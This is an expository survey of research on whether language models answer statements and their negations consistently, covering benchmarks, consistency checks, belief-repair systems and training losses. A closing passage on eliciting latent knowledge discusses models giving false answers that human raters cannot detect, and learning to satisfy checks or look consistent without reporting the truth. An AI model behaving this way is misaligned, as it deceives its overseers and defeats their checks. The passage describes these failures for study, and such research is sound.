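Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, found that GPT-5.2 leans strongly towards answering no. They took 235 claims from articles on syntax, treated them as true, and negated them with software. GPT-5.2 judged each claim and each negation separately, accepting 51.5% of the original claims and rejecting 89.0% of the negations.

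These two figures are enough to work out the direction of its same-side answers. The share of yeses to S counts the double yeses plus the pairs answered yes and no. The share of yeses to not-S counts the double yeses plus the pairs answered no and yes. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives

share of double yeses − share of double noes = share of yeses to S + share of yeses to not-S − 1.

For GPT-5.2 this is 0.515 + 0.110 − 1 = −0.375. It therefore said no to both sentences in at least 37.5% of pairs.

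The word "not" doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. GPT-5.2 rejected false claims about equally often whether or not they used a negative word to contradict the original statement. Simple classifiers could not distinguish true claims from false ones by style, although that test used only 88 sentences.

Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute the lean toward rejecting claims more to caution than to lack of knowledge. When GPT-5.2 saw a true claim next to its negation, it picked the true one about 75% of the time, far more often than it accepted true claims on their own. But it would also score 75% if it knew the answer for half the pairs and guessed on the rest, because half of those guesses would be right. The results fit GPT-5.2 not knowing whether roughly half of these specialist claims are true, and saying no when unsure.

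A model with this kind of bias should give the same answer to a statement and its negation, whether the original statement is true or false. The bias may also depend more on how the question is asked than on the model, as Qwen's two opposite biases suggest. GPT-5.2 accepted 69% of the true claims when they came in lists of ten.

### The question doesn't mean what the tester intended

A model sometimes gives the same answer to a question and its negation because it reasonably interprets the negated question differently from how the tester intended. For example, it may take "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" as a leading question, like some in BoolQ, and answer yes if it judges that he will be there.

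Hasan and colleagues tested this by comparing "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions that use "not correct" and "not valid", which have the same right answers. The table shows the percentages of correct answers and of "yes" answers for five models.

| Model | Correct, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Correct, "not correct" or "not valid" | Yeses, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Yeses, "not correct" or "not valid" |
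|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 18 | 24 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78 | 21 | 10 | 66 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78 | 14 | 10 | 76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67 | 26 | 37 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26 | 26 | 98 | 98 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 18% is far below chance, so it was mostly answering the opposite question. It can't have a general problem with negation, because it usually handled "incorrect" properly. DeepSeek-R1 32B said yes to nearly everything under both wordings, which is consistent with a bias toward yes. Across all 29 models, "Does it not follow that...?" had the worst results, at 29% correct, while the other standard negated wordings scored between 49% and 58%. One of those was "Is it not probable that...?", so the word "not" doesn't always cause this problem.

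Scope can produce a different error. One claim that Catalán Gris and Gerdes used is that in Warlpiri, an Australian language, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject (a subject in a particular grammatical case). Its negation is "intransitive verbs do not combine with an absolutive subject". If some do and others don't, both sentences are false. A model could therefore reject both without contradicting itself, which may explain some of the cases where GPT-5.2 answered no to both.

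Double negatives make it easy to lose track of what a question means. One of Hasan and colleagues' patterns asks whether "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that it is not probable that he will not be there. The models were right 58% of the time on this pattern, compared with 74% for the simpler step from "probably" to "might". But they did even worse on some patterns without a double negative, so the double negative may not be the reason. If a model does lose track, its errors should not lean consistently towards yes or no.

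### Telling the causes apart

The most useful step is to separate the pairs by whether the original statement is true or false. The table shows which error to expect from each cause.

| Cause | Original true | Original false |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" has too little effect | yes to both | no to both |
| The negation sounds like a leading question | yes to both | no to both |
| Training text states few negative facts | no same-side error | no to both |
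| The "negation" is only a contrary | no same-side error | no to both, sometimes correctly |
| Lean towards yes | yes to both | yes to both |
| Lean towards no | no to both | no to both |
| Double negatives or random variation | scatter | scatter |

Rewording the negation can distinguish between two causes that predict the same errors. If a model stops giving the same answer to a statement and its negation when "Is it not correct that...?" is changed to "Is it incorrect that...?", it was probably responding to a leading question. If the suspected cause is that the negation is only a contrary, meaning that both statements could be false, it can be reworded as "It is not the case that...".

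In Hasan and colleagues' test, the smallest Qwen3 model leaned towards yes regardless of the content, while Gemma 3 27B's answers depended on the inference but not enough on the negation. The Qwen3 model answered yes to both a question and its negation more often than it answered no to both, by 84 percentage points when the inference was valid and 85 when it was invalid. For Gemma, double yeses were ahead by about 44 points on valid inferences, and double noes by about 38 on invalid ones. The doubtful answer key makes the figure for invalid inferences less reliable, but doesn't affect the one for valid inferences. The wording "Does it not follow that...?" can explain at most 20 of the 44 points, because it was one of five wordings.

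On some benchmarks, inconsistent answers could come from either a lean towards yes or too little sensitivity to negation. BECEL negates only items whose original answer is positive, so either could explain why models often answer yes to both an item and its negation on its sentence-matching task. Adding negated versions of items whose original answer is no would help separate the two explanations only if exactly one member of each pair must be true.

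The experiment by Li and colleagues includes 320 false original statements and 160 true ones. If Qwen's first-token readout had ignored "not", it should have often answered yes to both a true statement and its negation. But when Qwen gave the same answer to a statement and its negation, that answer was almost always no. A shortage of negative facts in training could explain why it answered no to true negations, but not why its probabilities for the affirmative statements were also too low. A general tendency to answer no is consistent with both results.

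## Does consistency show that a model is right?

A model's answers to a statement and its negation are consistent if both are right or both are wrong, so the model's accuracy limits how inconsistent it can be but doesn't determine how inconsistent it is.

Suppose a model judges a share a of the statements correctly and a share b of the negations, and gets both right in a share x of the pairs. It is right about only the statement in a − x of the pairs and about only the negation in b − x. The share of inconsistent pairs is therefore

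(a − x) + (b − x) = a + b − 2x.

The largest x can be is the smaller of a and b. For the smallest x, spread the errors over as many pairs as possible. They then affect 2 − a − b of the pairs, or all of them if that number is above 1, so x is a + b − 1 or 0, whichever is larger. Substituting these two values gives

|a − b| ≤ inconsistent share ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b).

If a model judges 80% of statements and 80% of their negations correctly, it can be inconsistent on anywhere from 0 to 40% of the pairs, depending on how often its two errors fall on the same pair. Jang and colleagues show both extremes in an example of ten pairs. If the errors are independent, the inconsistent share is 32%. On claims about syntax, GPT-5.2 got 51.5% of its verdicts right on one side and 89.0% on the other, so its inconsistent share must be between 37.5% and 59.5%.

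Each inconsistent pair contains exactly one right answer, so if a share i of the pairs is inconsistent, the model's overall accuracy is between i/2 and 1 − i/2. A model that is inconsistent on 40% of pairs gets between 20% and 80% of its answers right. A model that is never inconsistent could get anywhere from 0 to 100% right.

The table shows some extreme cases. Suppose exactly one of three labels applies to each item, as in the test by Li and colleagues, and we ask a model about every label and its negation. We count the last model's answer as yes when it gives a probability above 0.5.

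| Model | Statements right | Negations right | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong about everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Says yes to everything | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Gives every label 1/3 and every negation 2/3 | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The last model can give its answers without reading the items. Its probabilities sum to exactly one for every pair and for the three labels together. The model is also calibrated, because a third of the labels apply. It would have scored better on complementarity than Jev, the model built to output probabilities.

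If a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the deviation. For example, if they sum to 1.3, at least one is off by 0.15 or more. Both probabilities can still be wrong when they sum to 1.

Consistency can still be evidence that a model is right. If a model judges 80% of statements and 80% of their negations correctly, and its errors are independent, it gets both answers right in 64% of pairs and both wrong in 4%, so 94% of its consistent pairs are right. But if it is always wrong on both when it is wrong on one, all its pairs are consistent and only 80% are right. For a model that is right 40% of the time with independent errors, only 31% of consistent pairs are right, so consistency is evidence against its answers. Without an answer key, we can't tell which of these models we have.

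### Checking answers that nobody can mark

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using inconsistency to find errors in models that are better at a task than the people checking them. A person may be unable to judge either of two answers but still see that they can't both be right.

They began with chess, where such models already exist. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 0.6% of 200,000 random positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Giving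 Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Leela plays at a superhuman level despite its inconsistencies. An inconsistency shows that a particular answer is wrong, but a model can make such errors and still be very good overall.

Fluri and colleagues then asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events that nobody could check at the time. In one of their 175 negation pairs, one question was whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and the other was whether they will hold half or fewer. The models reasoned step by step, and the researchers took the median of several answers.

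They also tried prompting the model to write down the opposite question first and then answer both. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answers missed by more than 0.2. The last column covers Bayes' rule, which requires p(A given B) × p(B) to equal p(B given A) × p(A).

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.6 | 30.8 | 68.6 |
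| GPT-3.5 Turbo, opposite question first | 37.1 | 41.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4, opposite question first | 2.9 | 17.3 | 68.6 |

GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo about negation but only slightly more consistent about Bayes' rule. So a model can nearly pass the simplest check while failing a harder one most of the time. Random variation between answers explains little of the inconsistency. When the researchers repeated identical questions instead of paraphrasing them, they found less than a fifth as many large inconsistencies.

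The special prompt cut GPT-4's large misses on negation from 19 pairs to 5. Its misses on paraphrases rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 questions, which could be chance. Fluri and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others. They had no outcomes to compare the forecasts with, so they couldn't tell whether the more consistent forecasts were also more accurate.

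GPT-3.5 Turbo did much better when it decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects. Its decisions were inconsistent in only 5% of cases, where it denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the same person's criminal record worse. Fluri and colleagues think this task was easier because each record had only a few features, so a simple rule could cover them all. But a simple rule can be consistent and still be bad, since a judge who denied bail to everyone with a previous conviction would pass this test.

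The same paper suggests that consistency tests could detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may be true in a long cross-examination, where a liar has to keep many details straight. Such a test seems unlikely to work for a single negation pair, because a model that falsely denies a statement only has to affirm its negation to stay consistent.

### Do more consistent models give better answers?

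A very accurate model has to be fairly consistent. If it gets 95% of statements and 95% of negations right, at most 10% of the pairs can be inconsistent. Consistency and accuracy will therefore tend to rise together from weak models to strong ones, even if consistency adds no information beyond any other measure of ability.

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) found such a pattern in Claude, Mistral and GPT models that have since been replaced. They used 696 sets of three claims, such as "a bird has a wing", "a blackbird is a bird" and "a blackbird has a wing". They counted a model as coherent on a set if it accepted the first two claims and then the third. This tests whether a model follows an implication, not whether it judges a statement and its negation consistently.

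Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate model, with 91.1% of answers right, and also the most coherent, at 88.6%. Claude 2.0 was the least accurate, at 71.0%, and the least coherent, at 72.6%. But Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B had almost the same accuracy (86.4% and 87.9%), and their coherence differed more (73.7% and 83.5%).

Ward and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and coherence, but the correlation is about 0.7 when calculated from the 14 models' final scores. Part of the correlation arises because a model that gets all three claims right is automatically coherent on them. The researchers also tested the implication in reverse. A model that accepts that a blackbird is a bird but denies that it has a wing should also deny that birds have wings. The reported correlation between this kind of coherence and accuracy was only 0.41.

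### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested the link between consistency and accuracy for negation itself, using forecasts on questions whose outcomes were known. They used 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 of the questions they had a language model write from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

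Each question had a title and a detailed description of what would count as a yes. GPT-4o wrote the negated version of both. In a second request, a language model checked the result and rejected the pair if the new criteria didn't negate the old ones. This check matters because forecasting questions can be hard to negate. If "yes" requires a landing on Mars that SpaceX has announced, for example, the negation has to include an unannounced landing.

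The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They answered each question separately. o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason before answering, failed 58% of the negation pairs from the websites and 52% of those from the news.

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25. The table shows how the Brier score correlated with inconsistency on the arbitrage metric. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

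| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on college-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

According to the paper's introduction, its consistency metrics correlate positively with forecasting performance on both sets of questions. This holds for the ten checks combined, but not for negation alone. On the news questions, forecasters that were less consistent about negation did slightly better, if anything. The noise-based measure gave similar results, with correlations of 0.67 and −0.13.

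These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, several of them variants of the same model. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval around the −0.36 runs from about −0.75 to 0.21, so there may be no relationship on the news questions. The interval around the 0.60 runs from about 0.10 to 0.86. The 0.60 is also barely higher than the 0.55 for exam questions, which have nothing to do with forecasting. On this evidence, we learn little about a forecaster from its negation consistency that we couldn't have guessed from its general ability.

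The conditional check, which requires p(P) × p(Q given P) to equal p(P and Q), did much better. One reason may be that it is harder to pass with uninformative answers. A model that always answers 50% passes the negation check but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues also made 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. These will let researchers test whether consistency today predicts accuracy over several years. That matters more than the short-range result, because a proxy for accuracy is of little use when the questions resolve within a few months.

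### Forcing a forecaster to be consistent

If inconsistency causes bad forecasts, removing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to test this. It asks a model for the probability of an event, writes the negated question, and asks for that probability too. It then returns the compromise probability that the trader in the arbitrage metric would choose. For example, if the model answers 0.70 for the event and 0.60 for its negation, ArbitrageForecaster returns 0.555 for the event.

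One round of this doesn't guarantee consistency. When a user asks about the negation, the system negates that question, and the result may be worded differently from the original. So the researchers also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions. The "and" check requires the probability of two events both happening to be no higher than the probability of either one, and no lower than the sum of their probabilities minus 1.

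| Rounds | Negation pairs failed | "And" checks failed | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 20% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 33% | 45% | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 22% | 53% | 0.041 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 11% | 59% | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 4 | 9% | 65% | 0.046 | 0.201 |

The system became much more consistent about negation, but less consistent overall and less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that their experiments showed no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks. For negation, this summary is too favourable, since the Brier score got worse in the first round and never recovered.

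The system's Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.176 after one round when it combined its answer to each question with its answer to a paraphrase instead of a negation, so combining answers isn't harmful in itself. Negations most likely gave a different result because GPT-4o mini forecast the negated questions less accurately than the originals. The simple average of two forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the average of their two scores. The system averages log-odds instead, so this holds only roughly, but it suggests that the forecasts for the negated questions would have scored about 0.22 on their own. If so, the system made the two answers agree by moving the better one towards the worse one.

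These were preliminary runs with one small model from 2024. The researchers tried only a few combinations of checks, partly because four rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question. A stronger model that handles negated questions as well as ordinary ones might benefit from the same procedure. Another approach is to train a model to be consistent, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better.

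### Consistency and calibration

A model can be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the sentences are true, and still be inconsistent. For example, suppose a model judges five pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation. In three pairs, it gives the true sentence 0.8 and the false one 0.2. In the fourth it gives both sentences 0.8, and in the fifth it gives both 0.2. Four of the five sentences given 0.8 are true, as is one of the five given 0.2, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these sentences even though two of the five pairs are inconsistent.

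Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, object to calibration for a related reason. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They argue that researchers should also test whether a model's confidence obeys the probability axioms. None of their tests uses negation pairs, but one is similar. They collected 16 answers to each factual question from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and asked it, after each answer, for the probability that the answer was correct. Different answers to the same question exclude each other, so their probabilities should sum to one. On average, the sum differed from one by 5.1, so the model was often nearly certain of several incompatible answers.

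In another test, Matta and colleagues compared questions such as "Which river flows through the capital of Austria?" with easier versions such as "Which river flows through Vienna?". Anyone who is right about the first should be right about the second, so confidence in the first should never be higher. When they measured confidence by how often the 16 answers agreed, it was higher for the harder question in 31% of cases. Some of these violations may be noise, because 16 answers give only a rough estimate and the count includes small differences. With written confidence, the violation rate was 4.9%, but only because almost all the probabilities were close to 1.

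According to the paper's abstract, common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the axioms unchanged, but the detailed results are more mixed. Asking a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. Confidence in a two-step question should equal the product of the confidences in its steps, and the model's average deviation from this rule also fell, from 0.244 to 0.144. Its sensitivity to paraphrasing hardly changed.

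Further training on human preferences had a different effect on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but the deviation from the product rule grew by 15%, and the model's confidence no longer distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Calibration improved in both experiments, but coherence improved in only one. Each experiment used only 200 questions per task, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

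## Can models be made more consistent?

There are two ways to reduce a model's contradictions. One is to adjust its answers afterwards without changing the model, as ArbitrageForecaster does. The other is to train the model further to be more consistent.

### Storing answers and repairing them

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a system that records a model's answers and changes the ones that clash with the rest. The model was Macaw, a question-answering version of T5, and the questions were about 85 kinds of animals and plants. The system works as follows:

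1. It asks the model whether a sentence such as "a poodle is a dog" is true, and stores the answer with the model's confidence in it, say 0.9.
2. It looks up rules that connect the sentence to others. "If X is a dog, then X has a tail" might have a weight of 0.8. The researchers took 2,612 such rules from databases of common knowledge.
3. A solver looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost. Overriding an answer costs the model's confidence in it, scaled by a constant, and breaking a rule costs the rule's weight. Computer scientists call this a weighted MaxSAT problem, and standard software can solve it.
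4. Before asking a new question, the system can remind the model of three stored answers on the same topic. Macaw wrongly said that swallows have gills, but answered correctly after a reminder that swallows are not fish.

In one case, Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, which violated the rules. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have caused further conflicts with answers such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "a pine is a vertebrate".

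The table shows the results after the system had answered all the questions. Consistency here is the share of rules the system obeyed, out of those whose "if" part it accepted.

| | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |

Using both together raised the F1 score only slightly further, to 86.6.

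Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the test was made. Kassner and colleagues labelled some of the facts by hand and used the rules to work out the other labels, so the solver was enforcing rules that had helped to produce the answer key. Macaw's errors also suited this kind of repair, because most were false sentences it accepted, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", and rules about what a thing can't be are good at catching those. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true.

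The solver sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, which counted as weak evidence of being a cat under the rules. Together, these two answers outweighed the first, so the system's final answer was that a rat is a cat.

BeliefBank stores a "no" to "a poodle is a bird" as the belief that a poodle is not a bird, without a separate question about the negation. It therefore can't store both a statement and its negation as beliefs. The contradictions it repairs are between different facts.

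### Finding the rules automatically

BeliefBank needs someone to supply the rules. ConCoRD, introduced by Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, instead uses a second model to predict whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. In their example, a model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects the contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the second most likely one, "Kabul".

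On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the solver the hand-collected rules instead, consistency rose to 93.4%, but the F1 score fell to 86.2. A more consistent system can therefore get more facts wrong. On questions about pictures, ConCoRD raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%.

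### When the model accepts both S and not-S

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that deals with negation directly. Given a multiple-choice question, REFLEX prompts the model to explain why each answer might be true, then to judge whether each statement in the explanation is true. It repeats this process for the new statements. It also writes the negation of every statement, prompts the model to judge it separately, and adds a rule that exactly one of the two is true. A typical question produces more than 350 statements.

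In one contradiction from the paper, the model accepted both "Spiders give live birth" and "Spiders do not give live birth". Suppose its confidence was 0.9 in the first and 0.7 in the second, and the rule that exactly one is true has a weight of 1.0. Keeping both statements breaks the rule, which carries a penalty of 1.0. Dropping the true statement carries a penalty of only 0.7, so the solver drops it and keeps the false one.

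Suppose the model also accepts "Spiders lay eggs" with confidence 0.8, and there is a rule with weight 0.6 that animals that lay eggs do not give live birth. Keeping only "Spiders give live birth" then also breaks this rule, which adds 0.6 to the penalty.

| Statements kept | Cost for the pair alone | Cost with the belief about eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only "Spiders give live birth" | 0.7 | 1.3 |
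| Only "Spiders do not give live birth" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The choice with the lowest total penalty is now the correct one. For a negation pair alone, the solver can only keep the answer the model was more confident in, so any improvement on that must come from the model's other beliefs. If the rule had a weight of only 0.5, the solver would leave the contradiction in place, because breaking the rule would add a smaller penalty than overriding either answer.

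Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of science questions, using a T5 model with 11 billion parameters:

| | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Removing the rules that link statements to their negations lowered consistency on a development set from 96.1% to 90.4%, a larger drop than from removing either of the other kinds of rule. But accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests.

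REFLEX can get a question wrong because the model's other beliefs are false. In a sample of 50 questions that it got wrong, uncorrected false beliefs contributed to about 30% of the failures. For example, the model correctly denied that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water. But it was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to match those beliefs.

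### Training on negated examples

A repair system has to run on every question, and it leaves the model itself as inconsistent as before. Training could avoid both problems.

The simplest method is to add more training examples. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) extended question-answering datasets with new questions whose answers follow logically from existing ones. If the answer to "Is a whale bigger than a mouse?" is yes, the answer to "Is a whale smaller than a mouse?" must be no. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) treats this use of antonyms as a form of negation consistency. But such questions are only contraries, because both answers are no when two animals are the same size. In the *BeliefBank* paper, Kassner and colleagues describe the resulting gains in accuracy as slight, and say that several other training methods produced none.

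Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, penalised a model for asserting the negation of a known fact. One such penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the false sentence. The penalty is near zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Because the false sentence is already known to be false, the penalty pushes the model towards the right answer and not just towards any consistent pair. If all the known facts are affirmative, though, a model can avoid the penalty by rejecting every sentence that contains "not".

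García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), cited by Hasan and colleagues, built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that fine-tuning on it improved models' handling of negation but did not fully fix it. Fine-tuning can also make models more consistent when they use a database to check claims that combine several facts with "and", "or" and "not".

### Putting the logic into the loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used a loss that measures how likely the model's answers are to satisfy a logical rule. For a negation pair, the rule is that exactly one statement is true. Treating the two answers as independent, the loss is

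−log[p(S)(1 − p(not S)) + (1 − p(S))p(not S)].

The same method works for other rules, such as "if an albatross is a bird, then it is an animal". Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on facts and rules from BeliefBank and tested it on facts held back from training. The table shows factual accuracy and negation consistency, averaged over four prompt styles.

| Model | Factual accuracy (F1) | Pairs with opposite verdicts |
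|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted to reason step by step | 0.52 | 40% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 13% |
| 7B trained on labelled facts only | 0.21 | 10% |
| 7B trained on the negation rule only | 0.22 | 48% |
| 7B trained on facts and implications | 0.98 | 1% |
| 7B trained on facts, implications and negation | 0.75 | 82% |

The model trained on facts and implications had almost perfect factual accuracy but did not learn how negation changes a statement's truth. It gave a statement and its negation the same verdict 99% of the time, so it must have misjudged nearly all the negations.

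Training on the negation rule alone raised consistency from 34% to 48%, still slightly below the 50% expected from coin flips, but lowered factual accuracy from 0.27 to 0.22. The paper's text describes the change in accuracy as a gain, but its table shows a fall. The model's score for following implications from its own answers also fell, from 45% to 14%.

Combining the rules gave the best balance. A similar combination raised Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, from 0.45 to 0.73 on factual accuracy and from 42% to 80% on negation. Llama 2 became somewhat worse at ordinary language use. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 52 to 62.

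How well the training carried over depended on the kind of test:

- **New animals and plants.** Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on facts about seven entities and tested it on 85 others. It scored 0.96 on factual accuracy and 0.99 on implications, compared with 0.91 on both for ConCoRD.
- **Narrower categories.** They trained Llama 2 7B on properties of six categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 subtypes. Factual accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but negation consistency rose only from 26% to 42%.
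- **Longer chains of reasoning.** Training on implications in BeliefBank also helped with multi-step implications in EntailmentBank. Training on negation alone did not help there and sometimes made the model worse.

The EntailmentBank result is less impressive than it sounds. A chain counts as broken only if the model accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, so a model that accepts every statement would get a perfect score.

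### Training without labels

All the successful versions in that experiment used facts that people had already labelled. Andrews proposes a penalty that needs no labels. A program generates events whose logical relations are known in advance, such as rain in Boston and no rain in Boston. It gets the model's probability for each event and adds to the training loss the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. For a negation pair, this is half the absolute deviation of the two probabilities' sum from 1. The program can also word the same event in several ways, so that the loss penalizes sensitivity to wording.

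This penalty treats uncertainty better than the logical loss does, as the table shows.

| p(S), p(not S) | Logical loss | Betting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 |

A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 40% chance is consistent, so the betting penalty is zero. The logical loss, however, falls to zero only when the model is certain that one statement is true and the other is false, so it encourages overconfidence.

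Andrews reports no experiments with the penalty, but cites related work in which training improved coherence. Betz and Richardson, for instance, trained models on their own output, using synthetic data. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a program that follows the rules of probability, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

### Removing the contradiction but keeping the error

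Both penalties in the table treat probabilities of 0.9 for a statement and 0.1 for its negation the same as 0.1 and 0.9, although one pair is close to correct and the other far from it. A model that starts with 0.9 for a false statement and 0.7 for its true negation can satisfy either penalty by lowering the 0.7, which makes it more consistent but less accurate. The logical loss favours this change, because it falls twice as fast when the 0.7 is lowered as when the 0.9 is.

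We can work out when removing contradictions improves accuracy. Suppose a share i of the pairs is inconsistent, and training or repair settles a share q of those pairs in favour of the right answer. Each pair used to contain one right answer and now contains either two or none. If the other pairs stay the same, overall accuracy changes by

i(q − 0.5).

If 40% of pairs are inconsistent, accuracy rises by 8 percentage points when the model resolves 70% of those pairs correctly and falls by 4 points when it resolves only 40% of them correctly. If the model resolves them at random, accuracy doesn't change.

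Even then, the user can no longer find wrong answers by comparing the model's judgments on a statement and its negation, because the wrong answers are now consistent with each other. A model can also satisfy the betting penalty by giving every statement a probability of 0.5 or, like Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model, by becoming almost certain about most statements. Andrews recommends the penalty only alongside other training signals.

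Training a model for accuracy may also make it more consistent. Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model by rewarding it according to how events turned out. Its violations on the consistency checks by Paleka and colleagues fell, although the training did not reward consistency.

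## Why is negation consistency used to find truth directions without labels?

A model can output a false statement even when its activations contain the right answer, because its training doesn't directly reward truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot trained to keep users engaged may make compelling but false claims. Rewarding answers that look true to human raters doesn't solve this, since the model may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect.

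In such cases, one could try to read the right answer from the model's activations with a probe. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, as Singh and colleagues did with their true and false sentences. But probes would be most useful for questions that people can't answer, which have no reliable labels.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary example to explain why labelling only the easy questions may not be enough. An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, the system must represent the tampering in some form to predict the picture correctly, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. If we train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where people are sure of the answer, it could learn to answer from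 its own model of the world or to give the answer that a person watching the video would give. These two rules agree in every labelled case and differ only when the camera fools people.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising inconsistent answers across different situations, but suspected that a system could learn to look consistent without reporting the truth. Burns and colleagues used consistency more simply, to search the activations of existing models.

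### The argument for the constraint

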